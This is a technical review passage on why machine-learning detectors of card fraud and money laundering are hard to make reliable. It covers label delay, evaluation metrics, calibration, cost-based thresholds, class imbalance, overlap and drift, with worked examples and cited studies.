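# Reliability of machine-learning detectors of fraud and money laundering: rare cases, overlapping behaviour and drift

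## How banks look for fraud and laundering, and what makes it hard

Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency firms process very large numbers of payments, a small fraction of which are criminal. Some are frauds, such as a purchase with a stolen card number. Others are steps in money laundering, which means moving the proceeds of crime through accounts and purchases until their origin is hard to trace. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (Deprez, Vanderschueren and colleagues, 2025) cites a United Nations estimate that criminals launder around 2 to 5% of world GDP. Firms search for both crimes with software that scores payments or customers for risk and sends the most suspicious ones to human investigators. In older systems, experts write the scoring rules by hand. In newer ones, a machine-learning model, or detector, derives the rule from past cases that somebody has given a label,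 either illicit (fraud or laundering) or legitimate (everything else).

Machine-learning detectors of fraud and money laundering are hard to make reliable because illicit cases are rare and often look like normal behaviour. Criminals and ordinary customers also change their habits, and confirmation of which cases were illicit arrives late or never.

### From payment to decision

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes the layers of control that a card payment in an online shop passes through, based on an industrial partner's system. The terminal layer first checks the card's status, the balance, the spending limit and the number of attempts, all within a few milliseconds. The payment is then tested against blocking rules, which are if-then statements written by investigators. The real rules are secret, so the paper gives an invented example that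 denies any internet payment on an unsecured website. Because a blocking rule refuses a payment outright, it has to be quick and very rarely wrong. Payments that pass these checks go through, and the search for fraud continues afterwards.

The system then adds context from the cardholder's history, because a raw payment record holds little more than a card, a merchant, an amount and a time. It computes further features, the numbers on which a model works, such as average weekly spending, payments so far that day and the place of the last purchase. A €900 purchase of electronics is unremarkable on its own but unusual for a customer who normally buys groceries. Both hand-written scoring rules and the model use these features. A rule might give a score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after one on another continent, while the model's score is an estimated probability of fraud. A score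 above a set threshold produces an alert. An investigator then phones the cardholder, records the payment as genuine or fraudulent, and blocks the card if it was fraud.

Investigators can check only a few alerts a day and may start ignoring them when too many prove false. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore count only the highest-scoring payments as alerts, up to the number investigators can check that day. Some firms also let software act without a human. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), which draws on Booking.com's own experience, describes one such system that can block a purchase or demand extra verification.

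Monitoring for laundering follows the same basic steps as monitoring for fraud, but more slowly. Launderers spread their activity over time and across many parties, and single transactions often look normal, so banks frequently examine a whole account or customer instead. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a scheme in which an analyst judges whether the activity behind an alert has an innocent explanation, needs further watching, or deserves a full case. The bank then either dismisses the case or sends a suspicious activity report (SAR) to the authorities.

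An inheritance or the sale of a house can trigger an alert because the sum is unusual for the account, according to the US bank examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. A bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, counted from when a review finds the activity suspicious. Because these deadlines are loose, *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) treats real-time detection as largely unnecessary for banks and proposes running its model in periodic batches after a rule-based filter.

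### Fraud labels and laundering labels

The quickest labels for card fraud come from investigators' phone calls, but these cover few payments, nearly all on cards that the system already suspected. Most other fraud labels come from victims who dispute a charge. According to the payment company Adyen's *Dispute timeframes*, cardholders generally have up to 120 days from the transaction to do this, and up to 540 in some Visa and Mastercard cases, such as travel bookings. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the usual label delay, the time between a transaction and knowledge of its true class, at 30 to 180 days.

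Payments that nobody disputes are labelled genuine by default. In the system of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, this happens after a waiting period of, for example, a month. If cardholders have 120 days to dispute a payment, some frauds will therefore enter the training data as genuine payments, and the ones cardholders never notice will keep that label. When a firm automatically blocks a payment, the payment is never completed, so the firm suspects fraud but has no proof. Tax and colleagues mention the usual remedy, a control group of payments that the firm approves whatever their score. This yields unbiased labels, but the firm knowingly lets some fraud through.

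Laundering has no direct victim to report it, so a bank's labels come from its own officers' decisions about what looks suspicious. FFIEC calls the decision to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells banks that they need not confirm the underlying crime. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) notes that the authorities seldom tell banks what became of a SAR. It defines the detector's task as estimating F(x) = P(y = 1 | x), the probability of label 1 given features x, and raising an alarm whenever F(x) reaches a threshold, where y = 1 means that a transaction *should be reported*. A model that fits such labels perfectly reproduces the officers' decisions, but it may still miss launderers, partly because a launderer whom nobody reported usually appears in the data as a legitimate customer.

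### The models

Banks still widely use rules, which are easy to read but laborious to maintain. The simplest learned model is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get z, and converts z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A decision tree sorts cases through a series of splits, such as whether the amount is above €500, until each case reaches a final group with a predicted class. A random forest combines many trees, each of which can choose from only a random subset of the features at every split. Gradient boosting also combines trees but builds them in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain after the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are common implementations of gradient boosting.

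A graph neural network works on a map of connections, such as one with accounts as points and payments as lines between them. Each layer mixes a point's features with those of its neighbours, so after two layers an account's score reflects accounts two payments away. This helps in detecting laundering, which involves several parties, though Jensen and Iosifidis point out that a bank sees only the transactions to or from its own clients.

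Anomaly detectors need no labels. An isolation forest, for instance, repeatedly splits the data at random and treats cases that end up alone after few splits as outliers. But outliers are often legitimate, and Tax and colleagues warn that a change to a website can alter customers' behaviour overnight and give investigators a large number of false alarms.

### How to measure a detector

Suppose a detector examines 100,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent, and flags 400.

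| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 99,580 | 99,600 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are illicit, here 80/400, or 20%. Practitioners call it yield when investigators have reviewed the alerts. Recall is the share of illicit cases that the detector flags, here 80/100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.32. Accuracy is the share of all cases classified correctly, here 99.66%, but a detector that flagged nothing would score higher, at 99.9%.

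These figures apply to one threshold. A lower threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, so researchers also measure performance across all thresholds. ROC-AUC is the area under a curve of recall against the false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate cases that the detector flags. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen illicit case scores above a randomly chosen legitimate one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

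PR-AUC and ROC-AUC react differently to prevalence, the share of cases that are illicit. If only 10 of the 100,000 payments were fraudulent and the detector's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, it would catch 8 frauds among about 328 alerts. Precision would drop from 20% to 2.4% and PR-AUC would also fall, but ROC-AUC would not change. Because experts can investigate few alerts, Lucas and Jurgovsky (2020), in *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning*, add two measures: precision among the K highest-scoring transactions, and the area under the precision-recall curve only up to a recall of 0.2.

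None of these measures tests calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in fifty of the payments that score 0.02 turn out to be fraud. Halving well-calibrated scores would make the probabilities wrong but leave both areas unchanged, because the ranking stays the same. Calibration matters when a bank uses the scores to estimate losses. A score of 0.02 on a €1,000 payment implies an expected loss of €20, perhaps enough to justify a phone call, but if the true probability is 0.002, the expected loss is only €2.

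A detector can also score well because the test is faulty. Leakage occurs when a model is given information in training or testing that it would not have in real use, such as a monthly spending average that includes purchases made after the payment being checked. Randomly dividing past payments into training and test sets can also cause leakage. In a widely used public set of card payments, 37.5% of consecutive frauds occur within 60 seconds of each other, according to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026). A random split may put one fraud from a burst in the training set and the next in the test set, which inflates the model's score because it was trained on part of the same attack.

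Training on earlier cases and testing on later ones guards against this. *ChequeMark* (2026), which presents a detector of fraud in business deposits, lists such a time-ordered split among the improvements its own evaluation still needs. Even with this split, the training labels must have been available when the model was trained. For example, a bank training a model in April could not have used a dispute that arrived in June about a payment in March.

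### Imbalance, overlap and drift

Class imbalance means that one class is far rarer than the other. In Cyprus, about 0.01% of card payments by number, or one in 10,000, were fraudulent in 2024, as Cyprus Mail reported in *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). In the public card data the rate is 0.173%, roughly 17 times higher, so a detector's precision on that data may overstate its precision on ordinary card payments.

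Overlap means that illicit and legitimate cases have the same recorded features, so no rule can separate them fully. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some criminals split their cash into smaller deposits to stay below that limit. A market trader may also deposit $9,500 after a good week, and the two deposits can be identical in the bank's records. *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, and bank regulators, confirms that an amount near the limit is not by itself enough to require a suspicious activity report (SAR). No algorithm can tell identical records apart, but a person can sometimes do so by obtaining new information, such as the trader's till receipts. This is one reason to keep a human at the end of the process.

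Drift is change over time in the joint distribution of features and labels. Illicit cases may become more or less common, and illicit or legitimate cases may start to look different. In the simplest form, prior shift, only prevalence changes. Bank transfers in Europe show a more difficult form. Rules in force since 2020 require stricter proof of identity when customers pay, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) reported in 2025 that the rules still worked against the frauds they were designed for. But fraudsters increasingly persuade customers to make the payment themselves. Such scams were the main reason customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024. A detector trained to spot someone other than the customer using an account would now face payments that the customer approved. Legitimate behaviour also changes, with the seasons or, as Tax and colleagues note,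 with events like COVID-19.

A reliable detector must catch illicit cases without raising more alerts than investigators can handle, and its scores must match the actual probability that a case is illicit. It must keep doing both after deployment, when prevalence and behaviour no longer match the training data, so good results on a test set are not enough to show that it is reliable.

### Where the evidence comes from

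Outsiders can seldom check detectors on real bank data. Payment records are sensitive, and Lucas and Jurgovsky found only one public sample of real card transactions. It has about 280,000 payments, of which 0.173%, or fewer than 500, are fraudulent. Its publishers transformed most of the features into anonymous combinations, so a reader cannot tell what a model has learned. The law also limits what banks can share about suspected laundering. In the United States, a bank may not reveal a suspicious activity report (SAR), and according to the FFIEC, it may not reveal that no SAR exists either. Regulators recently confirmed that banks may discuss possible fraud with customers as long as they don't disclose a SAR, Law360 reported in *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*.

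To work around the shortage, some researchers take public data, from finance or elsewhere, and deliberately vary the imbalance, the drift or the label delay. This isolates the effect of each but gives little evidence of how often it causes problems in practice. Others simulate a bank with launderers in it, so they know every label, but the simulated launderers behave only as the programmers imagined. In their 2023 review, Jensen and Iosifidis found only one public data set on laundering, a graph of 203,769 Bitcoin transactions from the analytics company Elliptic. Of these transactions, 2% are labelled illicit, 21% are labelled legitimate and the rest are unlabelled. Deprez and colleagues tested models on that data set and on simulated transactions from IBM, and they caution that results on open data can be overly optimistic.

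Studies of firms' own records are closer to the real task, but researchers often withhold the features they used, so others cannot repeat the work or compare it properly. Accounts of detectors in live use are the most direct evidence, but they are the hardest to check because they usually come from the companies that run or sell the systems.

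## Theory: why a rare class is missed

A detector trained on data in which illicit cases are rare may flag few or none of them. This can have four different causes, although researchers often blame class imbalance itself. The developers may have treated a missed crime and a false alert as equally serious. The software may flag only cases that score above 0.5, however serious each kind of error is, though a bank can change this threshold in seconds. The training data may contain too few illicit cases to show what they look like, which no change of threshold can fix. Finally, legitimate cases may dominate the training loss, the measure of total error that the algorithm reduces as it learns.

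### The cost-optimal threshold

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 10,000 payments a score of 0.05. About 500 of them will be fraudulent, and a bank that uses a threshold of 0.5 will miss them all. It misses them because each payment in the group is unlikely to be fraudulent, not because the model is biased against fraud. Flagging the whole group would replace about 500 missed frauds with about 9,500 false alerts, so if the two errors cost the bank the same amount, it should let the payments through.

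They rarely cost the same. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alert, C_FN the cost of a missed illicit case and p the probability that a case is illicit. Flagging the case costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and not flagging it costs p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed fraud and a false alert cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed fraud costs 25 times as much, the threshold is 1/26, or about 0.038. The bank should then flag the group that scored 0.05, because 9,500 false alerts cost less than 500 missed frauds, which cost as much as 12,500 false alerts.

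Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general form of this rule and applies it to card payments. In his example, approving a fraud costs the bank the full amount, while approving a genuine purchase earns it 2%. Refusing a genuine customer costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraud is worth $20 because it may prevent others. On a $1,000 purchase, the bank is therefore $40 worse off if it refuses a genuine customer than if it approves, and $1,020 worse off if it approves a fraud than if it refuses. The second error is about 25 times as costly, so the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud is 3.8% or higher. For a $100 purchase, the threshold rises to 15.5%.

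Prevalence does not appear in the formula because p already includes it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a payment is illicit, p/(1 − p), equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are prevalence divided by one minus prevalence, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more common the payment's features are among illicit payments than among legitimate ones. At a cost ratio of 25 and a prevalence of 0.1%, the features must be about 40 times more common among illicit payments to justify an alert. At a prevalence of 1%, about four times is enough. The threshold on a calibrated score is 3.8% in both cases. If prevalence has changed since training, the scores are no longer calibrated, and the bank must correct them before applying the threshold.

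When both kinds of error count equally, the best rule may never flag a rare class, even one that looks quite distinct. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (Fraiman and Fraiman, 2026) gives an example with one feature and a prevalence of 1%. The rare cases follow a normal distribution and the common ones a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails. The rule that maximises accuracy flags nothing until the centres of the two distributions are about 8.7 times the rare class's standard deviation apart. At 1% prevalence, a value must be 99 times as common among rare cases as among common ones before the probability that a case is rare passes 0.5. With the centres any closer, the Cauchy distribution's heavy tails place too many common cases among the rare ones to reach that ratio.

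Many banks know how many alerts they can review better than they know what an error costs. Fraiman and Fraiman prove that the best rule for a fixed capacity is to flag the cases with the highest likelihood ratios until the capacity is full. Correct probabilities rank cases in the same order as likelihood ratios, so a bank that has them can follow this rule by reviewing the cases with the highest scores. The resulting threshold does depend on prevalence, because more illicit cases produce more high scores while the number of reviews stays fixed.

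### Base rates, accuracy and false alerts

Take one million transactions, 1,000 of them illicit. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 800 illicit transactions and raises 9,990 false alerts, 1% of the 999,000 legitimate ones. Its precision is 800/10,790, or 7.4%. In general, with prevalence π, recall R and false-positive rate F,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the detector could raise only 800 false alerts, a false-positive rate of about 0.08%. For 90% precision, the rate would have to be about 0.009%.

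Jensen and Iosifidis cite evidence that over 98% of money-laundering alarms can be false, and present this as a weakness of traditional rules. It may be, but rarity alone can produce such a high share of false alarms. The detector in this example would also reach 98% at a prevalence of about one in 3,900.

A detector that flags nothing again has the higher accuracy, 99.9% against 99.0%. *Towards Competitive Classifiers for Unbalanced Classification Problems* (Ortigosa-Hernández, Inza and Lozano, 2016) explains this by writing accuracy as an average of the recall in each class, weighted by how common the class is. Here the illicit class has a weight of 0.001, so catching all of the crime instead of none adds only 0.1 percentage points to accuracy.

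Their preferred measures give the classes equal weight. The simplest is the plain average of the two recalls, which is 50% for flagging nothing and 89.5% for the detector. But equal weighting also implies an assumption about costs. The rule that maximises this average flags every case whose probability of being illicit exceeds the prevalence, here 0.1%. According to the cost formula, that threshold is right only if a missed illicit transaction costs 999 times as much as a false alert. That ratio is far too high when the missed transaction is a small card fraud and the false alert takes an hour of an investigator's time.

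Treating all errors as equally serious does more harm when it affects how the model is built. Many decision-tree programs first grow a large tree and then prune the branches that don't seem to reduce errors. Elkan notes that when all classes but one are rare, the widely used program C4.5 often prunes the tree down to a single group containing every case. All payments then get the same score. The pruned tree has to be retrained, whereas a model that ranks payments well but uses a threshold of 0.5 needs only a new threshold.

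### Too few illicit examples

King and Zeng (2001) showed in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events, such as wars in political science or fraud in banking. Suppose that frauds tend to be larger than legitimate payments and that the training data contain only five frauds. Thousands of legitimate payments show quite precisely how large such payments get, but five frauds are a poor guide to how small a fraud can be. The smallest of the five can't be smaller than the smallest fraud in the population and is usually larger, so the model tends to put the boundary between the classes too high.

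For a model with one feature whose weight is already known, King and Zeng approximate the bias in the constant term, the part of z that is the same for every case, as

(π − 0.5) / (nπ(1 − π)),

where n is the number of cases. When π is small, this is close to −1 divided by twice the number of illicit cases. The number of legitimate cases hardly matters. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, makes the same point with three samples that all have a prevalence of 2%. He considers 20 events in 1,000 cases a problem, 200 in 10,000 possibly acceptable and 2,000 in 100,000 ample.

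The table shows the formula's results for his samples and for a fourth with far lower prevalence. It also gives the standard error (the typical size of the random error) for the simplest case, in which every transaction has the same probability of being illicit.

| Illicit cases | All cases | Prevalence | Bias in the constant | Standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 1,000 | 2% | −0.024 | 0.23 |
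| 200 | 10,000 | 2% | −0.0024 | 0.07 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 2% | −0.0002 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 0.02% | −0.025 | 0.22 |

Making the illicit class a hundred times rarer while keeping 20 illicit examples barely changes the bias or the random error. The random error is much larger than the bias. A bias of −0.025 lowers the estimated odds by about 2.5%, whereas a random error of 0.22 can easily make them a fifth too low or a quarter too high. A real detector estimates dozens of weights from the same few illicit cases, so its errors are likely to be larger.

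King and Zeng identify a second source of underestimation. The usual calculation treats the estimated weights as exact, which makes small probabilities too small. Their correction adds (0.5 − p) × p(1 − p) × V to the estimated probability p, where V is the variance of the estimate of z. If p is 1% and V is 0.25, the corrected probability is 1.12%.

A bank should be cautious about raising every score in this way, because logistic regression with a constant term, fitted by the standard method, already gives the training cases an average score exactly equal to the proportion that are illicit. A correction that raises nearly all the scores will make that average too high. The bias is in z, which does not mean that the probabilities are too low on average. For a bank with few confirmed cases, random error is a more serious problem than this bias, and only more illicit examples or a simpler model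 will reduce it much.

### A training loss dominated by legitimate cases

Logistic regression and most neural-network classifiers learn by reducing the log loss. An illicit case with score p adds −ln(p) to the loss, and a legitimate case adds −ln(1 − p). If a share q of a group of similar cases is illicit and the model gives them all the score p, their average loss is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p = q. A model that minimises the loss on enough data will therefore give correct probabilities, however rare the illicit class is.

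Imbalance does affect how training reaches that minimum. Suppose training starts with a score of 0.5 for each of the million transactions. Each adds 0.69 to the loss, so legitimate transactions account for 99.9% of the total, and lowering every score reduces the loss fastest. Once all scores have fallen to 0.001, each illicit transaction adds 6.9 and each legitimate one only 0.001. The illicit transactions now make up about 87% of the loss, and the model can reduce it further only by telling the classes apart.

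In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) saw much the same sequence when they trained neural networks on 30 imbalanced data sets. Within three passes through the training data, the networks classified at least 99% of common-class cases correctly. Recall on the rare class typically fell to zero at first and the loss on those cases rose, then both improved. They describe this as neglect of the rare class. With a threshold of 0.5, one would also expect this from networks that have learned little beyond the base rate.

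The exceptions help to separate the causes. In one data set, the common class was 110 times larger than the rare class, but the classes were well separated and the networks learned both at the same rate. Another was just as imbalanced but had more than 1,290 rare cases. Its rare-class recall did not collapse at the start, though it improved more slowly than common-class recall. The collapse occurred in a set of 281 cases, seven of them rare, but not in a medical imaging set with similar overlap and slightly greater imbalance.

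The networks eventually classified nearly all their training cases correctly, including the rare ones, but their recall on new rare cases was generally much lower. By then, the problem was overfitting to the rare training examples, not too little weight on the rare class in the loss. This points to a shortage of rare examples, often made worse by overlap between the classes.

### Restoring probabilities after undersampling

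Developers often respond to imbalance by undersampling, which means training on all the illicit cases and a random selection of the legitimate ones. King and Zeng's data on wars had one record for each pair of countries in each year, and only 1,042 of the 303,814 records were of pairs at war. They found that deleting nearly 300,000 of the peaceful records had only a minor effect on their conclusions. The loss can be small because each case contributes information about the model's weights in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its estimated probability of belonging to the rare class. A payment with a probability of 0.2 therefore contributes about 160 times as much as one with a probability of 0.001.

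Elkan argues that changing the class proportions has little effect on Bayesian classifiers or on how decision trees are grown. He recommends training on the unaltered data, then setting the decision threshold from the misclassification costs. His argument does not extend to neural networks.

Undersampling also makes the scores too high, because the model learns from data in which crime is common. If π is the true prevalence and π_s the prevalence in the training sample, the correction is

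true odds = model odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π_s/(1 − π_s)].

Elkan proves an equivalent formula for any change in base rate. For logistic regression, King and Zeng make the same correction by adjusting the constant term.

Suppose a bank trains a model on all 1,000 illicit transactions and 1,000 of the 999,000 legitimate ones. The prior odds that a transaction is illicit are 1 to 1 in the sample but 1 to 999 in reality. A score of 0.9 means model odds of 9 to 1, so the true odds are 9 to 999 and the true probability is about 0.9%. That is well below the 3.8% threshold for a cost ratio of 25. The uncorrected score would have to reach 0.976 to justify an alert. A bank that flags every score above 0.5 is using a true threshold of 0.1%, which treats a missed crime as 999 times as costly as a false alert.

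The formula assumes that the bank chose the legitimate cases at random and that the sample is representative of each class. King and Zeng warn against comparing cancer patients from a hospital with healthy people from the general population, because the two groups also differ in how readily they seek care. A bank would make a similar mistake if it took its frauds from closely monitored accounts and its legitimate payments from all accounts.

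The correction leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, but undersampling itself can improve or worsen it. In the balanced sample, true probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2% become 50% and 67%, and a model can detect this wider gap more easily. But the model also has far fewer cases to learn from, so its estimates are noisier. The ranking improves only where the wider gap outweighs the extra noise.

Some developers estimate the correction from data using Platt's scaling, which fits a logistic regression to predict the true outcome from the model's score. *Using Platt’s Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* examines the limits of this popular method. One difficulty is that the formula above shifts the log-odds by a constant, and a logistic regression can reproduce that shift exactly only if its input is the log-odds rather than the raw score.

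### ROC-AUC and PR-AUC

The detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate can have a high ROC-AUC despite its precision of 7.4%. Even if it ranked transactions at random within the flagged group and within the unflagged group, its ROC-AUC would be 0.895, while its PR-AUC would be about 0.06. ROC-AUC measures the 9,990 false alerts as a share of the 999,000 legitimate transactions, which is only 1%. Precision compares them with the 800 illicit transactions that the detector caught.

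In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the common claim that PR-AUC is the better measure whenever classes are imbalanced. They searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim and found that researchers often made it without a citation or attributed it to work that did not support it.

The paper's own argument starts by writing both measures in terms of the false-positive rate. ROC-AUC is one minus the average false-positive rate when the score of each illicit case is used in turn as the threshold. For PR-AUC, each of these rates is first divided by the share of all cases that score above that threshold. The average is then multiplied by the share of legitimate cases and subtracted from one. The division gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, where few cases score higher.

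For example, if the highest-scoring payment is legitimate and the next is a fraud, swapping them raises the precision at that fraud from 1/2 to 1. If the 100th fraud is in place 1,001, just below a legitimate payment, swapping those two raises the precision from 100/1,001 to 100/1,000, a gain of only about 0.0001. The first swap therefore improves PR-AUC about 5,000 times as much as the second, but both improve ROC-AUC equally.

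McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on how people will use the scores. Where false alerts are expensive, mistakes among the highest-scored cases matter most, and PR-AUC gives these the most weight. Where missing a case is much worse than a false alert, it is more valuable to correct illicit cases with low scores, and PR-AUC gives these the least weight. By this reasoning, PR-AUC usually suits a card company that can phone only a few customers a day because of its limited capacity rather than the rarity of fraud.

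PR-AUC can also favour groups in which the illicit class is more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose the change that most improved overall PR-AUC. The ranking improved mainly in the 5% group, and in one version of the test it got worse in the 1% group. Their tests on four real data sets gave mixed results where prevalence was similar across groups, but showed the expected pattern where it differed more. If fraud is much more common in online payments than in shops, a bank that selects models by PR-AUC could neglect fraud in shops.

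*Resolving power* (2023) explains that if one detector's ROC curve is above another's throughout, ROC-AUC and PR-AUC both rank that detector higher. The two rankings can differ only when the curves cross, and PR-AUC then favours the detector that does better at low false-positive rates. But estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise in small samples with strong imbalance. If a detector ranks all 20 frauds in a sample above every legitimate payment, its PR-AUC is 1, and a single legitimate payment placed above them all reduces it to 0.87. With 2,000 frauds, the same mistake reduces it only to 0.996.

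## Theory: overlapping behaviour and missing labels

Even a bank with unlimited training data and the right threshold would miss some crime, because illicit and legitimate cases can have the same recorded features. The rarity of illicit cases also makes detection harder mostly because of this overlap. Banks find the overlap hard to measure, since undetected launderers appear in the data as legitimate customers.

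### The Bayes error

Let p(x) be the true probability that a case with features x is illicit. If all errors count equally, the best rule chooses the more probable class for each case, and it is wrong with probability p(x) or 1 − p(x), whichever is smaller. The average of this over all cases is the Bayes error:

Bayes error = E[min(p(x), 1 − p(x))].

No algorithm that uses the same features can make fewer errors on average, however much data it trains on.

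Suppose that each payment has a single feature, a score. Legitimate scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and illicit scores follow N(2,1). The ROC-AUC is then 0.92. With equal costs, the best rule flags every payment whose score is above

d/2 + ln[(1 − π)/π] / d,

where d is the distance between the two means and π is prevalence. The table shows how this rule performs when the means are two and six standard deviations apart.

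| Illicit mean | Prevalence | Cut-off | Recall | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 4.45 | 0.7% | 63% |
| 6 | 50% | 3.00 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 4.15 | 97% | 98% |

If 1,000 of one million payments are illicit and the means are two standard deviations apart, the best rule catches seven illicit payments and raises four false alerts. It makes 997 errors, only three fewer than if it flagged nothing. With the means six standard deviations apart and illicit payments just as rare, it catches 968 and raises about 17 false alerts. In this example, rarity mainly harms detection when licit and illicit payments overlap heavily.

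In the formula, lower prevalence raises the cut-off by an amount inversely proportional to d, so the cut-off moves furthest when the classes are close together. *A meta-algorithm for classification using random recursive tree ensembles* (2020), a work on particle physics, illustrates this with means one and four standard deviations apart. Going from 50% to 0.1% prevalence would raise the cut-off by 6.9 in the first case and by 1.7 in the second.

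Like high accuracy, a low Bayes error can be misleading when crime is rare. When the class means are two standard deviations apart, the Bayes error falls from 15.9% at 50% prevalence to just under 0.1% at 0.1% prevalence, while recall falls close to zero. Ortigosa-Hernández and colleagues averaged over distances from 0.01 to 10 standard deviations and also found that as one class becomes rarer, the best rule's accuracy rises but its average recall across the two classes falls.

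Changing the threshold has limited benefit. If a missed crime costs 25 times as much as a false alert, the threshold that minimises expected cost raises recall from 0.7% to 20% when the class means are two standard deviations apart, but precision falls to 8%. Raising both recall and precision requires features that separate the classes better.

### Experiments that vary imbalance and overlap separately

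In *A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance* (2011), Denil and Trappenberg tested support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with a boundary defined by a subset of the training cases, the support vectors. The data were points in a square divided into four strips that belonged alternately to the two classes. The researchers could blur the edges of the strips until the classes overlapped completely, and raise the share of the common class from 50% to 95%. They trained the SVMs on between 25 and 6,400 points and measured F1 for the rare class on new data.

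Imbalance alone had very little effect when the training set was large. It did harm in small sets because they contained too few rare cases to show where the rare class lay. Overlap alone lowered F1 steadily, by roughly as much as it would for the best possible rule. More data helped little when overlap was high.

To test whether overlap and class imbalance affect performance independently, Denil and Trappenberg added the separate losses in performance and compared this prediction with the results of SVMs trained on data with both problems. With large training sets, the SVMs did much worse than predicted. F1 dropped suddenly when overlap reached about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the common class made up about 78% of the data. Beyond that point, more training data made no difference.

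They attribute this to "covert overfitting", in which the boundary follows chance patterns in regions where the classes overlap. Cross-validation cannot detect it, because many different boundaries in such a region perform equally well on new data. In one test they removed more than half of an SVM's support vectors with almost no loss of performance. Most of the cases whose predicted class changed were in the overlapping regions.

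But that test used milder overlap and imbalance than those at the breaking point, and the two can interact strongly without any overfitting. In the two-Gaussian example, rarity alone lowers recall by three percentage points and overlap alone lowers it by 16. If these losses simply added up, recall would be about 81% with both present, but the best possible rule achieves 0.7%. When one class is much more common, a rule that counts all errors equally assigns nearly every ambiguous case to that class.

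In *On the combined effect of class imbalance and concept complexity*, Ghosh, Bellinger and colleagues (2021) ran similar experiments on neural networks. Each data set had 10,000 cases drawn from two five-dimensional normal distributions, and the rare class made up between 1% and 50% of the cases. The distance between the distributions increased in ten steps, from complete overlap to full separation. In the first three steps, overlap severely reduced the networks' performance, and imbalance reduced it further. By the fifth step, the networks classified the test cases perfectly even when only 1% of the training cases belonged to the rare class. Using five hidden layers instead of one made almost no difference, except where the classes overlapped completely and there was nothing meaningful to learn.

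The networks behaved similarly on photographs of clothing. Cutting the rare class to 2.5% of the training data hardly changed the simplest network's results on the easiest pair of garments, but on the two hardest pairs it lowered the geometric mean of the recalls for the two classes by around 70%. Such measures depend on the threshold, so the experiments cannot show how much of the loss a lower threshold would have recovered.

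Other work agrees on the general pattern. *Class Imbalances versus Class Overlapping* (Prati, Batista and Monard, 2004) had already argued that imbalance is not the direct cause of poor results and that overlap matters too. In the artificial data of *Revisiting Data Complexity Metrics Based on Morphology for Overlap and Imbalance* (2020), performance fell more steeply with overlap when the classes were also imbalanced. But *On the joint effect of class imbalance and overlap* (2022), a critical review, notes that several of these studies tested only one classifier or one family of classifiers, on very different kinds of data. The exact point where performance breaks down is therefore unlikely to apply to a bank's model, particularly as Denil and Trappenberg's rare class never fell below 5%.

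A bank can examine the overlap in its own data, though not control it, by looking at the nearest neighbours of known illicit cases. *A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem* (Zhao, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes an index based on these neighbours. Suppose legitimate cases outnumber illicit ones by 100 to 1, and one of the five nearest neighbours of an illicit case is also illicit. The local share of illicit cases is 20%, but it would be 100/104, or 96%, if the two classes had equal total weight. The difference of 76 percentage points measures how much imbalance affects that case. If all five neighbours are illicit, the difference is zero. A high value does not mean that giving illicit cases extra weight would solve the problem, because this would also raise the scores of their legitimate neighbours.

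### Small disjuncts

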